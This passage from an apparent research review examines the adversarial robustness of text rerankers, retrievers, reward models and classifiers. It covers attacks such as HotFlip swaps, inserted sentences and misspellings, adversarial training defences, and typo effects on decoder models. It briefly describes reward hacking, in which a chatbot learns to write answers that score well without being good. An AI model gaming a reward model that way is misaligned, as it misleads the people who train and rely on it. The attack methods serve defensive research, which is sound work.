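Tamber and colleagues also tried one-step PGD on the embeddings, and training on paraphrases. For the second, they had a language model paraphrase each text and penalised the squared difference between the scores of the original and the paraphrase. The idea of training a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores comes from *reWordBench* (2025), a benchmark that applies 28 kinds of transformation to reward models' inputs. A combined method used simple edits, HotFlip swaps, insertions and PGD, but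 left out paraphrases because they had helped little.

Training used single changes, but the attacks could make hundreds, so even a model tested on the kind of alteration it was trained on faced a much stronger search than in training.

### What carried over

The table gives the reranker's results at medium training strength. The first three columns of figures show the average number of edits an attack needed, so higher is better. The last two show attack success rates, so lower is better.

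| Training | Simple edits | HotFlip swaps | Gap-filling swaps | Inserted sentence (%) | Inserted query (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 122 | 62 | 88 | 21.1 | 3.08 |
| Simple edits | 270 | 106 | 115 | 23.0 | 3.05 |
| HotFlip swaps | 202 | 178 | 111 | 21.8 | 2.96 |
| PGD on embeddings | 168 | 76 | 91 | 20.1 | 3.29 |
| Insertions | 112 | 52 | 83 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Paraphrases | 114 | 55 | 88 | 21.1 | 2.57 |
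| Combined | 273 | 151 | 116 | 0.32 | 0.03 |

Training on one editing attack also protects against others, even though some change characters and others change whole words. Training on simple edits more than doubled the number of simple edits an attacker needed, and raised the number of HotFlip swaps needed from 62 to 106. Training on HotFlip swaps also helped against simple edits. Training with PGD had a similar but weaker effect.

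Training on simple edits did not protect against inserted sentences, which succeeded in 23.0% of cases afterwards, compared with 21.1% before. At the highest training strength, the success rate of simple edits fell from 94.2% to 30.2%, but inserted sentences still succeeded 23.4% of the time. Training on insertions almost eliminated successful insertions but made the reranker slightly easier to fool with edits.

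The training penalises any rise in score after an insertion, and the test counts those same rises, which partly explains the size of that last improvement. However, Tamber and colleagues used different sentences for training and testing.

Combined training gives the broadest protection, though it is slightly worse than specialised training against HotFlip swaps and inserted sentences. It includes every attack in the table except gap-filling swaps, which no method used in training. Against those swaps, the combined reranker did no better than the one trained on simple edits alone (116 edits against 115). The result therefore mostly supports training on every alteration one expects to meet, and is much weaker evidence of protection against unexpected ones.

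*destroR* (Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar result with five encoders that classify the sentiment of Bangla texts. Every attack succeeded less often after training on all the attack types together than after training on paraphrases or back-translations alone. This study, too, tested the models on attack types they had trained on.

The scoring models became more robust without losing much accuracy. The reranker's average search quality, on a scale of 0 to 100, rose from 61.5 to 62.4 with combined training, and the reward model's accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.9%.

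### Why most attacks still succeed

Even after the reranker was trained on simple edits, attacks using such edits still succeeded in 75.6% of cases, largely because the attacker had up to 512 steps, with 256 candidates at each.

Tamber and colleagues show that testing against an attack with a small search budget can make a retriever look nearly secure when it is not. They tested a retriever trained on simple edits at high strength. When the attack's search was limited to 8 versions, 8 changes to each and 128 steps, training cut its success rate from 72.2% to 9.3%. With the full search, training cut the rate only from 99.7% to 78.0%.

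They therefore compare the number of edits, counting each failed attack as 512 edits. Even when failed attacks are excluded, the average for the reranker rose from about 98 edits before training to about 192 after it.

With hundreds of edits, however, an attack can also change the correct answer. One of Tamber and colleagues' examples starts with a passage about trees and the query "is caffeine an narcotic". After 128 gap-filling swaps, the passage ranks first, and its second half describes people falling unconscious from coffee poisoning. The passage is still nonsense but no longer clearly irrelevant. Unlike TextFooler, the search doesn't check whether edits preserve meaning, so some of its successes are probably not errors by the model.

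### Differences between the three models

Some of the transfer to unseen kinds of alteration depends on the model. The next table shows the number of simple edits needed and the success rate of inserted sentences for the other two.

| Training | Retriever: simple edits | Retriever: inserted sentence (%) | Reward model: simple edits | Reward model: inserted sentence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63 | 31.2 | 98 | 2.33 |
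| Simple edits | 161 | 29.5 | 256 | 1.79 |
| HotFlip swaps | 66 | 30.2 | 226 | 2.04 |
| PGD on embeddings | 80 | 28.2 | 148 | 1.99 |
| Insertions | 64 | 10.2 | 163 | 0.03 |
| Paraphrases | 62 | 29.6 | 128 | 2.23 |
| Combined | 163 | 10.4 | 276 | 0.03 |

Training on HotFlip swaps barely helped the retriever withstand simple edits, but it more than doubled the number of simple edits the reward model could withstand. Insertion training raised that number from 98 to 163 for the reward model, but it did not help the retriever or the reranker against simple edits.

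The experiment can't show whether being an encoder is why the BERT-based retriever transfers protection less well, because the three models also differ in size, pretraining, task, training data and the texts they score. The attacker's goal differs too. An edited passage has to beat every other passage in a collection of 8.8 million to fool the retriever, and 100 candidates to fool the reranker, while an edited answer has to beat only one other answer.

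Models of the same design can also differ greatly in robustness. Tamber and colleagues attacked three Llama-based reward models from the Skywork series that, to their knowledge, had not been adversarially trained. Simple edits succeeded against 86.0% of answers for the version with 1 billion parameters, 57.3% for 3 billion and 84.0% for 8 billion. To isolate the effect of architecture, a study would need to compare an encoder and a decoder of the same size, trained on the same data for the same task.

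Tamber and colleagues also tested the reward models against reward hacking, which none of the training had imitated. In reward hacking, a chatbot that trains on a reward model's scores learns to write answers that score well without being good. They trained one chatbot with an ordinary reward model and another with one that had undergone combined training. A language model judge preferred the second chatbot's answers in 46.3% of comparisons and the first's in 42.6%, with the rest tied. The gain is small but statistically significant. Part of it could come from better scoring in general, because at this size (8 billion parameters) combined training also raised the reward model's accuracy from 66.9% to 67.8%.

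### Alterations that people write

An automatic attack follows rules its designer chose, but people trying to fool a classifier may not follow those rules. Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023), in *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, tested whether training on automatic attacks protects against human ones.

Sinha and colleagues used Adversarial NLI (ANLI), a dataset for deciding whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it or does neither. In the first round of collecting the data, people wrote hypotheses that a BERT model got wrong. In two further rounds, people attacked stronger models trained on these examples. Sinha and colleagues trained a large BERT on the first round and tested it on all three. They then added artificial examples to the training data, some from word-substitution attacks and some from a T5 model trained to imitate the first-round human attacks. The table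 shows accuracy in per cent.

| Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human attacks from round 1 | 44.1 | 32.5 | 29.4 |
| The same plus TextFooler | 24.1 | 27.9 | 30.3 |
| The same plus BERT-ATTACK | 35.1 | 29.0 | 31.3 |
| The same plus direct imitations | 48.2 | 39.1 | 40.2 |
| The same plus steered imitations | 50.1 | 43.4 | 39.9 |

For the steered imitations, a small classifier guided the T5 model towards text with the intended label. Training on these examples raised accuracy from 44.1% to 50.1% on new examples from round 1 and by more than ten points on the later rounds. Adding word substitutions lowered accuracy on the first two rounds and raised it by only one or two points on the third.

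Guessing among three labels would give about 33% accuracy, so the original model was no better than chance on rounds 2 and 3. The improved models were still wrong more than half the time. Sinha and colleagues did not ask people to attack the improved models, so a determined human might quickly find new weaknesses.

Wrong labels don't explain the difference. Sinha and colleagues checked 100 artificial examples from each of three methods and found that 51% of TextFooler's, 39% of the direct imitations and 78% of the steered ones were labelled correctly. The direct imitations had the most errors, yet they helped and TextFooler's examples did not. Imitating human attacks in particular seems to matter. When the same steering method imitated ordinary inference examples instead, accuracy was only 33.5% to 33.9% on the three rounds.

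The method needs a fair number of human attacks to learn from. Direct imitation gave no benefit on the later rounds with 100 attacks, but raised accuracy there to roughly 36% with about 1,000. The evidence from a second task, hate-speech detection, is weaker. Steered imitations raised the area under the curve (where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) by only 0.02 on each of the two later rounds, about the size of the standard error.

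ANLI attackers wrote whole new sentences, so their examples are not strictly perturbations. Misspellings fit the term better. In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) collected more than 600,000 misspellings that people had used online. Their method, ANTHRO, groups words that sound alike and differ by only a few characters. It finds variants such as "republikan" and "diiirty" that random typo rules would rarely produce.

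They also checked how realistic the automatic attacks are by generating altered versions of more than 3,000 offensive words and searching for them in 34 million comments on news sites. Only 7.1% of TextBugger's versions appeared in the comments, compared with 55.7% of ANTHRO's.

As a defence, Le and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on misspellings from a separate collection of news comments. The next table shows attack success rates (%) on two tasks. The "mixed" attack can use either ANTHRO's or TextBugger's misspellings for each word.

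| Classifier | ANTHRO, toxic comments | ANTHRO, cyberbullying | Mixed, toxic comments | Mixed, cyberbullying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary training | 72 | 71 | 82 | 88 |
| BERT, trained on human misspellings | 41 | 35 | 72 | 67 |
| Network that reads only sounds | 14 | 15 | 86 | 92 |

Training on human misspellings roughly halved the success rate of attacks that used other human misspellings, but gave much less protection once the attacker could also use artificial ones. The network in the last row receives a code for each word's approximate sound instead of its spelling. It resists misspellings that keep the sound, but is more vulnerable than ordinary BERT to an attack that can change the sound.

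### Overlap or shared features

Protection might carry over to a new attack because it produces many of the same altered texts as the attack used in training. Alternatively, training might change the model's internal representations of texts in a way that also helps with alterations that were not in the training data.

There is good evidence for overlap. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (2021), a comparison of defences against word substitution, reports that every method it tested improved by a large margin when given the attacker's list of synonyms. It recommends assuming that a defender does not have that list. Overlap would also explain Le and colleagues' results, since a collection of news comments contains many of ANTHRO's misspellings and few of TextBugger's.

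But overlap can be very small even within one perturbation type. Chiang and Lee list 30 candidate replacements for the word "sets" from each of several sources. The nearest words in the counter-fitted vectors that TextFooler uses share no words with those BERT proposes to fill the gap. If protection depended only on overlap, training on one of these sources should give almost no protection against the other.

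Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, trained a BERT spam filter on messages with extra letters or invisible characters, then tested it on seven other alterations. One of these replaces letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, such as a Cyrillic "а" for a Latin "a". The filter caught 41.3% of these messages before the training and 79.7% afterwards. A filter trained on all the alterations caught 99.5%.

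Salman and colleagues emphasise the remaining gap of 20 points and conclude that protection mostly doesn't extend beyond the class of alterations used in training. Yet the partial training closed about two thirds of the original gap, even though extra letters and lookalikes produce different texts. Perhaps both break up familiar words, and the filter learned to rely on the rest of the message. Invisible characters and lookalikes are also alike in that both exploit the way computers encode text.

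Their evidence for strong transfer within a class is limited. On deleted letters, added spaces and three similar alterations, the partly trained filter came within 2.3 points of the fully trained one, but the untrained filter already caught 94% to 97% of these messages, so training could add little. They also seem to have reused a fixed set of altered messages instead of attacking each filter again after retraining.

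Formento, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *SemRoDe*, tried to produce shared features deliberately. They alter a tenth of the training texts with one word-substitution attack. During training, they compare the vectors that the model passes to its output layer for original texts, $h$, with those for altered texts, $a$. The training loss includes a penalty for the distance between the two groups, called the maximum mean discrepancy:

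$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(h,h')] + \mathbb{E}[k(a,a')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(h,a)].$$

Here $h'$ and $a'$ are further vectors from the same groups, and $k$ measures similarity, falling from 1 towards 0 as two vectors move apart. The result is zero if the two groups have the same distribution, and positive if texts are more similar within each group than across groups.

The next table gives BERT's accuracy, in per cent, on short reviews of films under attack. Each attack gets its substitutes from a different source. PWWS uses WordNet, and this version of TextBugger replaces whole words.

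| Training | PWWS | BERT-ATTACK | TextFooler | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21.2 | 32.6 | 13.8 | 5.8 |
| TextFooler's texts added to the data | 21.0 | 31.6 | 11.8 | 4.0 |
| Alignment with PWWS | 37.0 | 45.8 | 38.2 | 28.2 |
| Alignment with BERT-ATTACK | 38.2 | 46.6 | 40.0 | 29.4 |
| Alignment with TextFooler | 37.8 | 44.6 | 39.0 | 28.6 |
| Alignment with TextBugger | 37.4 | 47.6 | 39.4 | 28.8 |

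Adding TextFooler's texts to the training data did not help, even against TextFooler. Alignment helped against all four attacks, and it made little difference which attack had supplied the altered texts. A model did not do best against the attack it had trained on. Formento and colleagues found that any two of the four attacks shared only 1.6% to 10.4% of their substitutions, so overlap can't easily explain why training on one attack protected against the others.

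Shared features can explain protection against unseen kinds of alteration, but false robustness can too, because all four attacks used the same kind of greedy search, guided by the classifier's confidence. Recalibrating the models before the attack, as Raina and colleagues did, would help distinguish the two explanations.

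## How decoder-based models cope with altered text before adversarial training

Adversarial training should be credited only with improvements over what a decoder can do without it. Most of the recent measurements of decoders without adversarial training come from prompted models and use random errors instead of attacks, so they estimate average rather than worst-case robustness.

### Random typos

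*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 decoders from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, in 12 languages. The program used in the tests imitates typing mistakes. For instance, it swaps two letters only if different hands type them. It leaves numbers unchanged, so typos cannot change the answer to a maths problem, and it puts no typos in the instructions.

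With one typo for every ten words, the models lost between 3.7% and 9.9% of their clean score, depending on family and size. The loss varied a lot by task. Qwen stayed almost as accurate at deciding whether one sentence follows from another, but fell from just over 50% to about 45% on reading comprehension. The loss also varied by language. Gemma's average score with typos was 2% higher than its clean score in English, but 10.6% lower in Bengali.

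Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, measured larger losses in accuracy. They altered 10% of the words, replacing one letter in each with a neighbour on the keyboard or swapping it with the next letter. The table gives average percentage accuracy over four tasks: yes/no questions about a passage, physical common sense, choosing how a text continues, and school maths.

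| Model | Unaltered | Neighbouring key | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8 | 81.5 | 85.8 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning on | 90.5 | 75.8 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 79.8 | 81.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9 | 73.2 | 70.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.4 | 68.0 | 63.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6 | 55.0 | 53.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 58.8 | 47.6 | 45.9 |

Inserting fillers such as "um" and "you know" changed the accuracy of the four smaller models by less than two points on every task.

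GPT-5.4 is the newest closed model in these tests, though stronger ones have since appeared. It answered only 100 questions per task, so the apparent harm from reasoning is uncertain. On physical common sense, neighbouring-key typos lowered its score by 8 points with reasoning and 16 without, but reasoning clearly did not remove the problem. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Korean typos also lower the accuracy of Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3.

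The exact size of the losses is hard to determine. In three experiments by Zhu and colleagues with the same kind and rate of typo, Llama-3.1-8B lost 18, 5 and 38 points on school maths. The experiments used different numbers of problems, but that seems unlikely to explain such a wide range. Some of the errors may also be answers in an unusable form. With swapped letters in 20% of the words, Mistral-7B scored 47.9% on two-option questions about physical common sense, below the 50% expected from guessing.

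The way researchers generate typos also affects accuracy. Zhao and colleagues tested a 4-billion-parameter Gemma on maths problems, using either their realistic typos or typos generated without regard to keyboard layout. At one typo per ten words, the model scored 53.8% with the realistic typos and 46.9% with the others. At seven per ten words, the scores were 38.8% and 12.0%. The researchers suggest that the models had already seen many real typos in pretraining.

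### Typing errors in Japanese

A single typo can do more damage in Japanese. People usually type Japanese words in Latin letters, and a program called an input method editor (IME) converts them into Japanese characters. Typing "sanka" gives 参加, "participation", but "sanak" gives 三亜k, which means nothing.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026) put five kinds of error into 384 multiple-choice questions and tested 11 models with 0.5 to 20 billion parameters. Average accuracy was 60.9% on the original questions, 56.2% with swapped keystrokes and 54.2% with wrong keystrokes. The losses were larger on common-sense questions, where accuracy fell from 84.7% to 73.8% with swapped keystrokes and 73.0% with wrong keystrokes.

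The other three errors had almost no effect. One replaces a word with another that sounds the same, such as "currently" with "original sin" (both "genzai"), and average accuracy was still 60.5%. Another converts English words partly into Japanese script, and the third replaces Latin letters and digits with wide versions. The effects may be small partly because some questions did not change at all. The sound-alike swaps come from a fixed list of words, and the other two errors only affect text with Latin letters or digits. On the common-sense questions, four of the models scored exactly the same under all three errors as on the originals.

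### Why models can understand typos and still lose accuracy

There is good evidence that decoder-based models can recover the meaning of misspelt text. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) reports that gpt-4.1-nano began several answers with "Likely a typo", although the prompt asked only for a multiple-choice answer. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) found that models with 1 to 32 billion parameters could answer correctly despite misspelt or deleted words. *Latent Undertow* (2026) found that most of a typo's effect on a model's internal vectors faded within about ten tokens.

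Whether a typo matters seems to depend largely on whether the model can recover the obscured information from the rest of the text. Zhu and colleagues tested this with maths problems that contain an irrelevant sentence. Swapping letters in the part needed for the solution lowered scores by 21.0 points, compared with 2.5 points for an equally long stretch of the irrelevant sentence. Recovery is probably easier in a film review, which often expresses its sentiment several times, than in a maths problem, which usually gives each quantity once.

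Part of the loss on maths comes from swaps that change the problem itself. Swapping the digits of 48 gives 84, which usually changes the correct answer, so a model that solves the problem as written is marked wrong. When the swaps hit a number, 77% of previously correct answers became wrong. The figure was 33% when they did not, so typos elsewhere also do harm.

Altered text can also hurt classification. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested whether models could identify what a user wants from a short request. Typos lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score by 1.3 points and the scores of the other competitive models by 6.9 to 26 points, though the study tried only one random set of typos. In a short request, a typo can easily hit the one word that reveals the intent. The difficulty of a task does not by itself predict how much typos will lower a model's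 score. *LANTERN* (2026) found that accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell steadily as typos increased, but found no clear trend on the harder science questions of GPQA.

Correcting altered text before the model answers does not reliably help. A spell-checker recovered 30% of the accuracy that Llama-3.1-8B lost to neighbouring-key typos on the yes/no questions and 13% on maths, but it lowered accuracy further on both when letters were swapped. When the model rewrote the text before answering, its accuracy on the yes/no questions fell from 73% to 13%, because it also rewrote parts of the passage that the questions depended on.

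### Formatting changes and debiasing

Prompted models are also sensitive to changes that leave every word intact, such as a different separator between the label "Question" and the question. *perturber* (2026), a software service that generates such variations, cites earlier work in which formatting alone caused large differences in accuracy.

Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, measured the effect of random changes to format and text, and proposed a remedy that needs no labels. The text changes were typos, markup, and invisible or lookalike characters. They used Llama-3.1-8B, Olmo-3-7B and Qwen3-8B without instruction tuning, and took the first generated token as the label.

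The remedy is based on the observation that random changes can shift a model's scores in a consistent direction. Suppose a classifier answers "positive" when the score for that label exceeds the score for "negative", and the gap is +1 for a favourable review and −3 for an unfavourable one. If formatting changes lower the gap by 2 on average, the gaps become −1 and −5, and the classifier gets the favourable review wrong. Adding 2 to every gap corrects this error. But it also moves an unaltered unfavourable review with a gap of −1 to +1, so it can reduce accuracy on unaltered text.

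Zhou and colleagues call the average shift the perturbation-induced bias, and removing it debiasing. For an output $M$ of some part of the network with input vector $x$, the corrected output is

$$M^*(x) = M(x) - b(x), \qquad b(x) = w\cdot x + \beta.$$

The simplest version sets $w = 0$ and subtracts the same constant for every text. The more flexible version finds $w$ and $\beta$ by linear regression on pairs of original and altered texts. On one task, formatting changes had lowered Llama's score by 20.9 points. The constant correction recovered 11.1 points but lowered the score on unaltered prompts by 10.1, while the regression recovered 16.9 and lowered it by 1.9.

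A bound shows why the average shift matters. Let $C$ be the largest average shift for any of $m$ texts, and $V$ the largest variance of the change in output. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that the change for one text differs from its average by $t$ or more is at most $V/t^2$. Adding these chances over $m$ texts gives $mV/t^2$. If we set that equal to a tolerated failure probability $\varphi$ and solve for $t$, then with probability at least $1-\varphi$ no output changes by more than

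$$C + \sqrt{\frac{mV}{\varphi}}.$$

Reducing the variance alone therefore cannot bring the bound below $C$. But the bound is loose. With the study's values of $m = 70$ and $\varphi = 0.05$, its second term is 37 standard deviations.

The table shows the average results of the flexible correction. It gives the loss and the clean change as percentages of accuracy on unaltered prompts, with every label weighted equally.

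| Model | Change | Loss before debiasing | Share of loss recovered | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Format | 26.2 | 20.1 | −4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B | Format | 16.7 | 67.8 | −3.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Format | 17.9 | 93.4 | −2.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Text | 21.3 | 66.4 | −16.4 |
| Olmo-3-7B | Text | 26.9 | 51.1 | −12.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | Text | 2.8 | 55.2 | −1.1 |

The losses are larger than they would be on a typical task, because Zhou and colleagues kept only tasks where the changes lowered accuracy by more than 1%. The recovery figures vary widely between tasks, with a standard deviation of 97 points for Llama under formatting changes. For Llama under text changes, the correction recovers roughly 14% of clean accuracy on altered prompts but loses 16% on unaltered ones, so it is worthwhile only if most prompts contain such changes.

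The effect of text changes on Qwen also depends heavily on the task. They lowered its performance by only 2.8% on the classification tasks, but by 34.3 points on school maths, where it has to generate a solution. In a preliminary test, correcting the vectors in an early layer reversed 69% of that drop, whereas correcting them in a late layer made it much larger.

Debiasing corrects only the average effect of random changes, so these results do not show that it would stop an attack.

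### Encoders and decoders fine-tuned on the same data

A fine-tuned decoder under attack is the more relevant baseline for adversarial training of classifiers. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* compares ten models on detecting gender bias, political bias and hate speech. Each model was trained on 600 texts per task and then attacked with two synonym-based methods, TextFooler and A2T. The table shows percentages averaged over the tasks and attacks.

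| Model | Type | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Encoder | 110M | 74.4 | 46.5 | 39.8 |
| RoBERTa | Encoder | 125M | 76.1 | 41.5 | 44.2 |
| GPT-2 | Decoder | 117M | 73.7 | 43.9 | 41.5 |
| BERT-large | Encoder | 340M | 71.9 | 49.2 | 36.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | Encoder | 355M | 78.0 | 40.6 | 46.2 |
| GPT-2 medium | Decoder | 345M | 74.1 | 40.5 | 43.9 |
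| GPT-2 large | Decoder | 762M | 76.2 | 44.2 | 42.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | Decoder, LoRA | 1.5B | 78.0 | 49.5 | 39.7 |
| Gemma 2B | Decoder, LoRA | 2B | 75.2 | 55.9 | 33.3 |
| Phi-2 | Decoder, LoRA | 2.7B | 79.4 | 50.0 | 40.0 |

Among the three smallest models, GPT-2 falls between the two encoders, BERT and RoBERTa, on attack success. At the next size up, GPT-2 matches RoBERTa, while BERT is almost nine points worse. BERT and RoBERTa have the same design, so pretraining seems to matter at least as much here as whether the model is an encoder or a decoder.

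The three largest decoders have the highest attack success rates, but they were also the only models trained with LoRA, which freezes the pretrained parameters and trains small added matrices instead of updating all parameters. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of LoRA from that of size. It also does not control for pretraining data or tokenisers, and differences in the models' confidence could affect how well the attacks work, as Raina and colleagues showed for DeBERTa. With only 600 training texts, results may also vary considerably between runs. Using the matched pairs that Weller and colleagues trained would remove several of these differences.

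### The argument for leaving decoders out

Wang and Lin excluded decoders from their benchmark of defences mainly because the decoders they tried had lower clean accuracy than encoders. They argue that robustness means little in a model that is often wrong even on unaltered text. But they fine-tuned the encoders and only prompted the decoders. The table shows some of the clean accuracies they list, in per cent, for two sets of film reviews and for paraphrase detection.

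| Model | Method | SST-2 | MR | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Fine-tuned | 91.5 | 85.6 | 84.4 |
| RoBERTa | Fine-tuned | 93.8 | 88.7 | 87.0 |
| DeBERTa | Fine-tuned | 95.2 | 90.7 | 87.9 |
| Phi3-3.8B | Prompted, no examples | 87.2 | 83.4 | 74.3 |
| Llama3-8B | Prompted, no examples | 90.1 | 84.1 | 78.5 |
| Mistral-7B | Prompted, five examples | – | 88.9 | 76.2 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | Prompted, five examples | 98.0 | – | 76.0 |

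The encoders were trained on thousands of labelled texts for each task, while Phi3 and Llama3 were given no labelled examples in their prompts. Llama3 still came within 1.5 points of BERT on both sets of reviews. With five examples, Mistral-7B slightly outperformed RoBERTa on MR, and ChatGPT-3.5 outperformed every encoder on SST-2. Wang and Lin took the ChatGPT figures from another study, and all eight are even whole numbers, which suggests that ChatGPT was tested on only about 50 texts.

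These results are therefore poor evidence that decoders make inaccurate classifiers. In the bias-detection study, fine-tuned Phi-2, a smaller predecessor of Phi3, had the highest average clean accuracy of all ten models. Low clean accuracy would not be a good reason to exclude a model anyway, since accuracy under attack already reflects it.

The other objections are stronger. Results from a prompted model depend on the wording of the prompt, although adding an output layer and fine-tuning would largely avoid this. Large models also need far more computation, and Wang and Lin ran all their experiments on a single graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. They suggest that future work measure how vulnerable decoders are and test the same defences on them.

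## Why results from encoders may not hold for decoders

The min-max objective does not require an encoder, and gradient-guided attacks also work on decoders. *How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared a version of HotFlip with random tokens in the same positions on six GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 models. HotFlip changed the generated text more in all six. It is less clear how much decoders gain from training on the inputs these attacks find.

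*Beyond Clean Text* (Sijan, Rifat and colleagues, 2026) compared what encoders and decoders gain from training on noisy text, though without an attack. The models had to find the words in a Bangla news sentence that report an event and assign each event to one of 40 types. The encoders labelled every token, while the decoders generated their answers as short pieces of code. One version of each model trained on news sentences alone, and another also trained on automatic transcripts of television news, which contain many recognition errors. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, without and with the transcripts in training. The typing errors are simulated, affect 10% to 40% of the words and did not appear in training.

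| Model | Type | Clean news | Transcripts | Typing errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BanglaBERT, 335M | Encoder | 68.9 → 68.8 | 58.3 → 69.4 | 50.3 → 52.4 |
| XLM-R, 550M | Encoder | 70.6 → 71.2 | 56.9 → 69.3 | 61.4 → 62.3 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | Decoder | 60.6 → 65.6 | 59.5 → 65.4 | 53.7 → 59.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | Decoder | 57.6 → 65.0 | 55.2 → 66.4 | 54.6 → 61.6 |

Sijan and colleagues conclude that noisy training helps encoders most, because it narrows the gap between clean and noisy scores more for encoders than for decoders. The table supports this for transcripts, the kind of noise the models had trained on. Against typing errors, the decoders gained more points than the encoders, but they gained about as much on clean news, probably because the transcripts nearly doubled the amount of labelled text. Subtracting the gain on clean news leaves a gain against typing errors of about two points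 for BanglaBERT and half a point or less for the other three models.

These results can't isolate the effect of architecture, because the decoders are at least seven times larger than the encoders, were pretrained differently, and produced their answers in a different form. The two encoders also differ greatly from each other. After training on clean news, typing errors lowered BanglaBERT's score by 18.7 points and XLM-R's by 9.2, compared with 6.9 for Gemma.

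The attention pattern is the only strictly architectural difference between encoders and decoders. A decoder's attention pattern almost always comes with next-token prediction. The readout depends partly on the attention pattern and partly on the developer's choice. In practice, encoders and decoders also differ in their tokenisers, training data, size, and use of low-rank fine-tuning and prompts, but developers could make these the same for both.

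### Attention in one direction

In every layer of a decoder, a causal mask blocks attention from each token to the tokens after it. If $h_i$ is the vector at position $i$ in any layer and $e_j$ is the embedding of the input token at position $j$, then

$$\frac{\partial h_i}{\partial e_j} = 0 \quad \text{whenever } j > i.$$

Suppose a decoder splits the film review from the first section into the same thirteen tokens as BERT. Replacing "beautiful", the tenth token, can affect only the last four vectors. Replacing "loves", the second token, can affect the last twelve. In an encoder, either replacement can affect all thirteen.

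The causal mask also limits where the model can repair an error. An encoder can use the later words "human nature" to interpret a misspelt "beautiful" and correct the vector at the misspelt word. A decoder's vector at that word depends only on the text up to that point, so the decoder can use "human nature" to correct the error only in the vectors of later tokens. Adversarial training should therefore teach a decoder to compensate after the alteration, and should help less when little text follows. The position of the alteration should matter less in an encoder.

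*Lost in the Prompt Order* (Ok and Lee, 2026) shows how much the causal mask can matter. Ok and Lee gave 21 decoders multiple-choice questions about a passage. Average accuracy was 69.3% when the passage came first and 54.5% when it came after the question and the answer options. With the passage last, the mask keeps information from the passage out of the options' vectors, and the models did about as well with no passage. For encoders such as BERT, the order changed accuracy by only 0.02 points. That comparison is weak if the encoders were close to guessing in both orders, but Ok and Lee also changed whether the options could attend to the passage in the decoders. With the passage first, blocking this attention cut accuracy to 42.5%. With the passage last, repeating the options after it raised accuracy to 62.8%.

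These experiments changed the order of the text but not its wording. Two other studies examined how damage spreads through attention. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) disturbed the internal vectors of Pythia-410M, a small decoder, and reports that restoring the original outputs of its attention layers removed 28.4% of the added loss when the disturbance had changed the vectors' direction and 15.2% when it had changed their length. Chan and colleagues restored one attention head at a time in GPT-2 (each attention layer has several heads working in parallel). Recovery tended to be greatest for heads that copy the tokens they attend to, which suggests that a wrong token does part of its damage when later positions copy it. The GPT-2 result is only a correlation, and encoders have attention heads too, so neither study establishes a difference between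 the architectures.

To isolate the effect of the causal mask, researchers could pretrain two models to fill in hidden tokens, one with the mask and one without, using the same data, tokeniser and readout. They could then fine-tune both adversarially and attack words at the beginning, middle and end of each text. If the mask matters in the way described above, adversarial training should improve the causal model's robustness least against changes near the end.

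### Where the classifier reads its answer

A BERT classifier usually uses the vector of a special token at the start of the text, and this token can attend to the whole review. The first token of a decoder can attend only to itself, so a classifier built on a decoder has to use the vector at a later position, usually the last, or combine vectors from several positions. A decoder that generates a label word also uses the last position, but its prompt often ends with an instruction, which puts several tokens between the review and that position.

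The distance matters because the effect of a typo is mostly local. *Latent Undertow* compared the internal vectors of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B on prompts with and without typos. At the typo, the vector kept roughly the same length but turned by 43 to 56 degrees on average. The effect fell below 15% of its initial size within about ten tokens. These typos did not change the number of tokens, so a shift in token positions cannot explain the result.

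For a classifier that computes a score $w\cdot x$, the angle limits the damage. Turning a vector of length $R$ by an angle $\theta$ moves its end by $2R\sin(\theta/2)$, so the score can change by at most

$$2R\,\|w\|\,\sin(\theta/2).$$

This limit is $0.85\,R\,\|w\|$ at 50 degrees. Ten tokens after a typo, the last-layer representation in Llama-3.1-8B had rotated by 4.7 degrees, which lowers the limit to $0.08\,R\,\|w\|$.

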